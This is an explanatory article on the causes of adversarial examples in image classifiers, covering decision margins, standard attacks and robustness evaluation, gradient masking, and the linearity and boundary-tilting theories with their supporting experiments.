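# Why adversarial examples exist: boundary proximity, predictive uncertainty, stalled training and their rivals

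## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A neural network labels the original correctly, an algorithm slightly changes the pixel values, and the network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence, although a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich.

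Most research on adversarial examples uses image classifiers, where a tiny change is easy to measure and check by eye. Defences have improved considerably since 2013, but researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a phenomenon "with mysterious origins" and list several competing theories before adding their own.

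### Scores, boundaries and margins

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits, is 2.

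Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the cat picture, the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, or about 0.13. If the correct answer had been "dog", it would have been about 2.1. Standard training uses only unperturbed data.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are tied. Crossing it changes the classifier's answer, for example from "cat" to "dog". The margin of an input is its distance to the boundary. A correctly classified picture therefore has an adversarial example within a given distance when its margin is smaller than that distance. Asking why adversarial examples exist means asking why margins are so small compared with the changes that people notice.

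Two definitions of distance are common. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets each value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is the standard limit in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

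### Estimating the margin

A little calculus gives a usable estimate of the margin. Take an input whose top class is $y$, choose a rival class $k$, and write $g(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$ for the difference between their logits. The two classes tie where $g$ is zero. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$g(x + r) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot r,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists how fast the gap changes as each pixel value changes. To reach the boundary, the second term has to cancel the first. A step of a given length shrinks the gap fastest when it runs directly against the gradient, and it then removes $\|r\|_2 \, \|\nabla g(x)\|_2$ from the gap. Setting that equal to $g(x)$ gives

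$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}.$$

A gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 put the boundary about 0.5 away.

In an image of 16 pixels where raising any pixel by one unit raises the gap by one unit, the gradient has 16 entries of 1 and a Euclidean length of 4. If the gap is 2, lowering every pixel by 0.125 brings the image to the boundary, because the 16 small reductions add up to 16 × 0.125 = 2. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.5, matching the formula, but an $\ell_\infty$ size of only 0.125. (For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the formula's denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, here 16.)

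With more than two classes, the estimated distance to the boundary is the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm over all the other classes. The class with the smallest ratio may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class with the third-highest score, a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 10 has an estimated distance of only 0.3.

High confidence doesn't imply a large margin either. Multiplying every logit in the cat example by 10 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.88 to within about two billionths of 1. The gap grows to 20 and the gradient norm to 40, but the boundary doesn't move.

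The formula is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies, so one step may stop short or overshoot. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles this by repeating the calculation. It computes the ratio for every rival class, steps to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It then adds up the steps and lengthens the total by 2 per cent, because the procedure often ends on the boundary itself.

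DeepFool is a greedy algorithm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the shortest path to the decision boundary, so its result is best read as an upper bound on the distance. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations it found averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's Euclidean length. For two small networks on CIFAR-10, the figures were 2.3 and 3.0 per cent. A cruder one-step attack gave 4.7 per cent for GoogLeNet, about 25 times DeepFool's figure, so margins measured with a weak attack can be far too large.

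### The attacks behind the numbers

DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary. Most other tests fix a perturbation size $\epsilon$ in advance and look for any error within it. The cruder attack in that comparison was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

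$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it projects the result back into the allowed region, so that every pixel value stays within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. The main defence, adversarial training, also uses PGD. It trains a network on adversarially perturbed inputs with their correct labels. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) follows a typical CIFAR-10 recipe, in which each training image goes through ten PGD steps of 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255 before the network learns from it.

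Researchers score defences by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because no attack can search every point in the allowed region. Like DeepFool's distances, it overstates the network's robustness when the attack is poor.

That bias had done real damage by 2020, when Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together AutoAttack, now the standard test. It runs four attacks:

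- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, a ratio of logit differences;
- FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation using linear approximations of the boundary, much as DeepFool does;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' creators had reported, and in 13 of those the difference was more than ten percentage points.

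### Gradient masking

Many of those inflated scores came from gradient masking: the gradient carries no usable signal, gradient-based attacks fail, and the adversarial examples are still there. The simplest cause is high confidence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla z_i,$$

and with only two classes it reduces to $-(1 - p_y)\,\nabla g$. So it points along the same line as the DeepFool step, but the factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks it. On paper the shrinking is harmless, because FGSM and PGD (in the $\ell_\infty$ case) use only the sign of each entry. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, though. If the logit gap is 200, the runner-up's probability is around $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest number that the usual single-precision format can hold. The computer rounds it to zero and the correct class's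 probability to 1. Every entry of the gradient becomes exactly zero, zero has no sign, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

Dividing all the logits by 100 brings the gap back to 2 and the runner-up's probability back to 0.12, so the gradient reappears. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so the decision on every input and the margin stay the same.

Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031 on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. With rescaled logits, it worked. In their full evaluation, the cross-entropy attack alone made the model look far more robust than it was. Accuracy was 81.30 per cent on clean images, 79.67 per cent under that attack and 40.22 per cent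 under AutoAttack.

Discontinuities, like rounding, can deprive an attack of a useful gradient. Another defence in the same evaluation made the network's output jump as the input changed, and robust accuracy under FAB was 79.28 per cent, the same as clean accuracy. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.44 per cent, and with more attempts to 8.0 per cent on a sample of 500 images. Anyone who claims that a change to training moved the boundary away from the data therefore has to rule out that it merely hid the gradient.

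### How robust the best classifiers are

Under tests of this quality, the most robust image classifiers remain some way from solving the problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack. These are the most robust models under $\ell_\infty$ attacks as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
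|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best standard models reach 99.5 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.0 per cent on ImageNet, so robust models are still less accurate on ordinary images. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues confirmed 62.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for Swin-L, a robust ImageNet model, on a sample of 1,000 images (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026).

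Reznik and colleagues also tested whether such models' decision boundaries match people's. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched human choices about half the time, but this tells us little because when two models always disagree on a two-way choice, their average agreement with people must be near 50 per cent. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

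### The facts to be explained

Tiny perturbations are enough to make a network misclassify an image. In the AlexNet experiment, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value.

They also suffice for nearly every input. Szegedy and colleagues reported finding an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Tests in 2026 had similar results for undefended networks. Salvatore and colleagues used a standard CIFAR-10 network that had 94.78 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0 per cent under attack. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two undefended face classifiers with test accuracies of about 95 per cent fell to 0 per cent on 1,024 images attacked with a perturbation limit of 0.031. An explanation must therefore cover ordinary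 pictures as well as unusual or ambiguous ones.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely causes errors. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and found perturbations, with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, that made the networks misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4 to 5 per cent of images. I think this contrast is weaker evidence for any particular theory than it looks.

 

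In the 16-pixel image, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.125 typically shifts the gap by 0.5, a quarter of the shift from the aligned perturbation, because most of the changes cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same calculation makes the random shift about 55 times smaller than the aligned one. Any classifier that is roughly linear near its data will be similarly insensitive to random noise, whatever determined the position of its boundary.

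Attacks transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues took digits perturbed to fool one network and tested them on networks with different architectures or initial weights, and on networks trained on a separate half of the data. Many of the digits fooled those networks too. The rates vary widely. Between the two small networks, perturbations made for the larger caused an error rate of 20.3 per cent in the smaller, and those made for the smaller caused 6.6 per cent in the larger. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the examples hardest to resist through adversarial training tend to transfer least. Even partial transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples result from accidents of a single training run.

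Linear models can be affected too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent after FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$. That $\epsilon$ is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits easily. Perturbations made for a linear model can also fool deeper ones. In Szegedy and colleagues' transfer tests, those made for a heavily regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.14, caused error rates of 47 and 48 per cent in the two small networks. Depth alone therefore can't explain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they sit in rare "pockets" of input space, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to too much linearity.

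### Where the boundary lies and how training put it there

Much of this literature conflates two questions. The geometric question is where a trained network's boundary lies and in which directions it is close. Researchers can answer that with DeepFool and similar tools, without knowing how the network was trained. The other question is why training produced this boundary when others would have classified the same data equally well.

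Answering the geometric question leaves the second one open. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists adversarial perturbations, but that standard training does not require it to learn one. Their experiment supports this. One kind of network misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM examples after standard training, and a larger version misclassified 17.9 per cent after adversarial training. FGSM is a weak attack, so the second figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, but the AutoAttack results in the table above also indicate that changing the training moves the boundary.

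In the distance formula, a margin can be small because the logit gap is small or because its gradient is steep, and rescaling the logits changes both by the same factor. A theory based on a network's uncertainty between its top two answers must therefore also account for the gradient, while one based on the direction of the boundary must explain why the gradient is so steep in directions that hardly matter for telling natural images apart.

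## Boundaries that lie close to the data: the tilting account

Natural images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If a decision boundary tilts towards the data along one of the latter directions, its accuracy barely changes, because few natural images lie far enough out in that direction to end up on the wrong side, but the boundary now lies closer to the images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the cause of adversarial examples. They were responding to two earlier explanations: that misclassified inputs sit in improbable pockets scattered through pixel space, and that neural networks behave too much like linear models.

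### Low-probability pockets

It is odd that a network can label new images well when almost every image has a misclassified neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified inputs are so improbable that they rarely appear in a test set, but that they are dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so one lies near every image.

Tanay and Griffin made the analogy concrete with a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. A real number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test set. But every input has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

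So high accuracy and universal vulnerability can coexist, but the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the non-linearity of deep networks, and calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them over the eight layers gives about 790,000. A tiny perturbation could therefore grow a great deal, but as they noted, a large bound doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out.

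Experiments soon contradicted the literal version of the hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and recorded the logits. The misclassified inputs formed one long unbroken stretch, and the logits changed almost linearly. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports boundaries close to test images throughout large, continuous subspaces. Misclassified inputs form broad regions, but random steps seldom reach them because few point in their direction.

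### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the fault lies in linear behaviour combined with a large number of inputs. A linear model with weights $w$ gives a perturbed input the score

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging perturbation is the FGSM step, which shifts the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

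where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average absolute weight. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is about 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and about 150 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. No single pixel has changed by more than 0.01 in either case.

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear units are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. If networks are linear enough, one step computed from the gradient should fool them. FGSM takes one such step, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15 per cent on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of 96.6 per cent in the wrong labels.

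Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a strongly non-linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4 per cent of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

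Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all learn roughly the linear function that best fits the task, a perturbation aligned with one should be aligned with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure for an RBF network was 54.3 per cent, still far above the one in nine expected if errors were spread evenly. Either the RBF network also behaves partly linearly, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed, or models share errors for some other reason.

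### Do the objections to linearity succeed?

Tanay and Griffin made three objections, of unequal strength.

The formal objection is that the argument accounts for how the perturbation's effect grows with $n$ but not for the growth of the score itself. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, $w \cdot x$ also grows in proportion to $n$, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, at each size. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. To make them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits, perturbations needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases,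 so having 51 times as many pixels barely reduced the change needed in each one.

This holds when the weights line up with the image, so that the terms of $w \cdot x$ add up as the terms of $w \cdot \eta$ do. But in a newly initialised deep network, the weights are random and many terms of $w \cdot x$ cancel. Engineers compensate by making the typical weight shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, which keeps the output at a steady size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated that an aligned perturbation then shifts the output by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so vulnerability grows with dimension, though more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues' formula implies.

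They proved this for networks before training and then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with them. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it.

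Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, including Tanay, attributed part of this result to batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). This common technique rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. The team trained a small network without it on MNIST digits 28, 56 and 84 pixels wide, and accuracy under a fixed $\ell_\infty$ attack was 66.7, 53.2 and 47.6 per cent respectively. Adding a single batch-normalised layer reduced accuracy to 22.9, 8.6 and 6.1 per cent. When they removed that layer and added weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises the sum of the squared weights, accuracy under attack was 87.9 per cent at both 56 and 84 pixels.

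So the formal objection is right that high dimension alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples. Dimension still matters for deep networks as people usually train them, because without enough regularisation they become more vulnerable as image size grows.

Tanay and Griffin's next objection is a counterexample. They defined two classes of 100 × 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. The score is then roughly the sum of the 5,000 right-hand pixels, which is 0 for a black half and 5,000 for a white one. To move a black image to the boundary at 2,500, an attacker has to raise every right-hand pixel by 0.5. This turns the right half grey, and people would also place the resulting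 image between the two classes. The model therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had written both that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples when it has enough inputs and that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* to cause them. The counterexample refutes only the second claim.

The remaining objection is about how the perturbations look, but it compares different datasets as well as different models. The perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.062 to fool a lightly regularised linear classifier on every training image, about the same as for their two small networks. Tanay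 and Griffin later produced faint, noise-like adversarial examples for a linear classifier. This undercuts the objection but helps their own theory, because if linear classifiers can have either kind of adversarial example, linearity does not explain the difference.

A newer finding counts more directly against the linearity explanation. Paiton and colleagues report that adversarial training makes decision boundaries flatter. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, we would expect robust networks to have more curved boundaries.

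### The geometry of a tilted boundary

In Tanay and Griffin's account, natural images occupy a thin surface in pixel space, the data manifold. The decision boundary must cross this surface somewhere between the classes, but it also extends into regions with no data, where it may run close to the surface. A small step away from the surface can then carry an image across the boundary. This can happen even when the boundary is completely flat.

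Their mathematics covers linear classifiers with two classes, $I$ and $J$, whose mean images are $i$ and $j$. Let $c$ be the boundary's unit normal (the direction perpendicular to it) and $c_0$ its offset. The signed distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is $d(x) = x \cdot c + c_0$. Moving $x$ by that distance gives its projected image, on the boundary. Moving it twice as far gives its mirror image,

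$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c,$$

which the classifier puts in the opposite class with the same confidence. By their strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if mirroring turns each class into the other, as it does with the black and white half-images. Otherwise, the strength of the adversarial examples affecting class $I$ is

$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|}\right).$$

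The strength is zero if the mirror image of one class mean is the other class mean, and it approaches a right angle as the mirror image becomes indistinguishable from the original.

This reduces to a single angle. The nearest centroid classifier assigns each image to the class with the closer mean, so its boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the means, and halfway along it. Call its unit normal $b$. The deviation angle $\delta$ is the angle between $b$ and $c$. Put the origin at the midpoint, so that the means are $i = -ab$ and $j = ab$, and suppose that the boundary passes through the origin. Then:

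- $i$ is $a \cos\delta$ from the boundary, so $\|i - m(i)\| = 2a\cos\delta$;
- $j - m(i) = 2a\,(b - \cos\delta\, c)$, which has length $2a \sin\delta$.

The ratio is $\tan\delta$, so the adversarial strength $s$ equals $\delta$, the angle between the boundary and that of the nearest centroid classifier. If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint, the class it has moved towards has the stronger adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin later expressed the same result in terms of distance in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018). When the classes are equally large, the average signed distance of the training images from the boundary is half the distance between the means, multiplied by $\cos\delta$.

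### A worked example

Take two classes centred on $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The data vary along the first axis only, and the second coordinate is always zero. A boundary through the origin with normal $(\cos d, \sin d)$ gives a data point $(x_1, 0)$ the signed distance $x_1 \cos d$. For any angle $d$ below 90 degrees, this has the same sign as $x_1$. Every such boundary therefore classifies all the data identically, but the margin of each centre is $\cos d$:

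| Angle $d$ | Margin of each centre | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | none |
| 45° | 0.71 | none |
| 60° | 0.50 | none |
| 80° | 0.17 | none |
| 89° | 0.017 | none |

At 89 degrees, the nearest boundary point to $(1, 0)$ is about $(0.9997, -0.0174)$. Almost the whole step runs along the second axis, which carries no information about the class.

The same example can be written with unnormalised weights $(1, \tan d)$, so that the score of a data point is $x_1$ whatever the angle. Every boundary in the table then gives the same scores, loss and accuracy, but the length of the gradient rises from 1 to 57. A classifier can therefore have a comfortable gap between its scores and still have a tiny margin.

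Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so tilting has some cost. For data with a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance $v$ along the original direction and $v_z$ along the direction of tilt, Tanay and Griffin calculated the proportion of points that change class when the inclination goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

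With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of 0.2 per cent of the points. If the tilt is at right angles to the line joining the class means, the same rotation reduces the distance from the means to the boundary to 16 per cent of what it was.

The variance of the data along the boundary's normal also limits how close the boundary can be to a class mean. If the boundary classifies most of the class correctly, the mean must be more than about one standard deviation away in that direction. Very small margins are therefore possible only in directions where the data hardly vary. Photographs have many such directions because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and fine, noise-like patterns are weak.

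Tanay and Griffin used the deviation angle to sort adversarial examples into three types:

| Type | Which classifiers have them | What they cost or gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The nearest centroid classifier | They remain even when the deviation angle is zero |
| 1 | Classifiers that deviate no further than the most accurate linear classifier | The deviation can buy accuracy |
| 2 | Classifiers that deviate further than that | Another classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable |

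If there are several equally accurate linear classifiers, the one with the smallest deviation sets the limit between types 1 and 2.

### Why training would tilt a boundary

A tilted boundary that classifies the data well nearly always exists, but that doesn't explain why training should find it. In the worked example, the second coordinate of every data point is zero, so the loss gradient for its weight is also zero. The weight keeps its starting value, and gradient descent would never introduce a tilt.

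Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilting to overfitting. If a few training images are corrupted or mislabelled, a boundary that separates the classes sensibly will get them wrong. But those images will differ from the rest by tiny accidental amounts in some directions, and the boundary can fit their labels by tilting steeply along those directions.

They tried this with the half-images, replacing 5 per cent of them with pure noise, so the expected error rate of any classifier was at least 2.5 per cent. An SVM with suitable regularisation, which allowed it to misclassify some training images, had a training error of 2.2 per cent and deviated by only 3 degrees from the nearest centroid classifier. Without regularisation, the training error was zero and the deviation was 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet,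 even though the SVM was linear.

On MNIST 3s and 7s, they trained SVMs at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation rose from 4 degrees at the strongest level to 83 degrees at the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions of low variance. The weights never moved into directions with no variance, which is consistent with the tilt coming from fitting accidental differences.

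Tanay and Griffin later described how regularisation does this. A linear classifier's score is the distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When that length is large, correctly classified images add almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the misclassified ones and tilts the boundary to accommodate them. When weight decay keeps the length small, the loss falls steadily as any image moves further onto the correct side. Training then increases the average distance of the whole training set from the boundary, which pushes the boundary towards that of the nearest centroid classifier.

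Results from 2013 fit this account. Szegedy and colleagues trained linear MNIST classifiers with three levels of weight decay. As the decay increased, the average distortion needed to fool the classifiers rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14. Test error rose from 7.4 to 9.4 per cent and then more than doubled to 20 per cent.

One of Tanay and Griffin's own experiments fits their explanation less well. They trained an SVM after whitening the digits, a standard preprocessing step that gives the data equal variance in every direction. With regularisation chosen for the best performance, its test error was 1.5 per cent, slightly better than on raw pixels, and gave no sign of overfitting. Yet when the boundary was converted back to pixel space, its deviation was indistinguishable from 90 degrees, about as tilted as a boundary can be, and a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to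 fool the SVM. The rescaling had given enormous weight to directions with almost no variance. Low-variance tilting is therefore not limited to cases of overfitting, the cause they proposed.

### What carries over to deep networks

The local part of the geometry carries over well to deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so in some region around each image it computes exactly the same scores as a linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin used this to extend their analysis, which gave the margin estimate in the previous section. A steep gradient along directions of low variance can therefore be interpreted the same way in a deep network as in a linear one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient length almost determined how vulnerable their CIFAR-10 networks were, whichever training method they used.

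A single angle cannot describe the tilt of a deep network's boundary, because a curved boundary has a different normal at every point. The nearest centroid classifier is also a poor standard for complicated classes. The average of all dog photographs, for example, is a brown blur, and departing from it is no reason to call a classifier suboptimal. The taxonomy depends on comparisons among linear classifiers, so it has no exact counterpart for deep networks.

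Weight decay works less well too. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$. The stronger setting reduced test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, and the perturbations needed to fool the network became larger and more visually meaningful. But they added that weight decay seemed to help less in more non-linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues had even less success with a related penalty on the absolute size of the first layer's weights. One setting left a network stuck above 5 per cent training error on MNIST, and weaker penalties gave no benefit.

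This may be a failure of weight decay rather than of the theory. Weight decay penalises the weights, which in a deep network are only indirectly linked to the gradient in pixel space. The whitening experiment has the same problem in a linear model, where the penalty applied to rescaled inputs and did nothing to prevent an extreme tilt in the original pixels.

### Does overfitting explain the tilt?

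Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks' adversarial examples are of type 2 and that overfitting causes them. The best support comes from *How benign is benign overfitting?*, in which Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that fitting wrong labels can make a classifier of any architecture vulnerable. Suppose a ball of radius $\rho$ in pixel space contains images of only one class. If one training image in the ball has the wrong label and the classifier reproduces it, every other image in the ball is within $2\rho$ of an error. If such balls cover much of the data and labels are flipped at random, then with enough training images every ball will contain a mislabelled one. But the number of images required grows with the number of balls, which may be enormous if the balls have to be small enough for a change of size $2\rho$ to be imperceptible.

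They also saw the effect in trained networks. They generated 4,000 training images by adding noise to one MNIST 0 and one MNIST 1, then flipped some of the labels. With plenty of noise, the network could memorise the wrong labels. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Far fewer appeared early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

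Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but concluded that removing them would not make networks robust, because networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised errors can explain. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) also reports that the labelling errors people naturally make harm robustness less than the uniformly random errors that most theorems assume.

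Sanyal and colleagues proposed a further cause that sits awkwardly with the tilting account: standard training produces boundaries that are too simple. They trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into the dataset's broader categories. It was less vulnerable, at every perturbation size they tried, than a network trained on the broad categories directly. Separating the subclasses had forced it to draw a more intricate boundary. For Tanay and Griffin, the safest boundary is the simplest one available, a flat surface halfway between two means. That is right for two compact clusters and can be wrong for a class made of many scattered ones. (The flattening that Paiton and colleagues measured doesn't contradict this, since a boundary can be flat near each image and still wind between clusters.)

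The tilting account also has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a boundary tilts to fit particular noisy images, networks trained on different images ought to tilt in different ways. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9 per cent in a network of the same design trained on the other half, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to an average distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 43 and 2.7 per cent. Some of the tilt must come from what the two halves have in common. Both have the same directions of low variance, which explains where a boundary is free to tilt but not why two networks should tilt the same way.

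Whether these networks were overfitting depends on the measure used. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept training their CIFAR-10 networks after the training loss had reached its minimum, and test accuracy improved further while robustness deteriorated badly. The networks were not overfitting as measured by accuracy, but they were as measured by cross-entropy loss on the test set, which had been rising since about the fortieth pass through the data.

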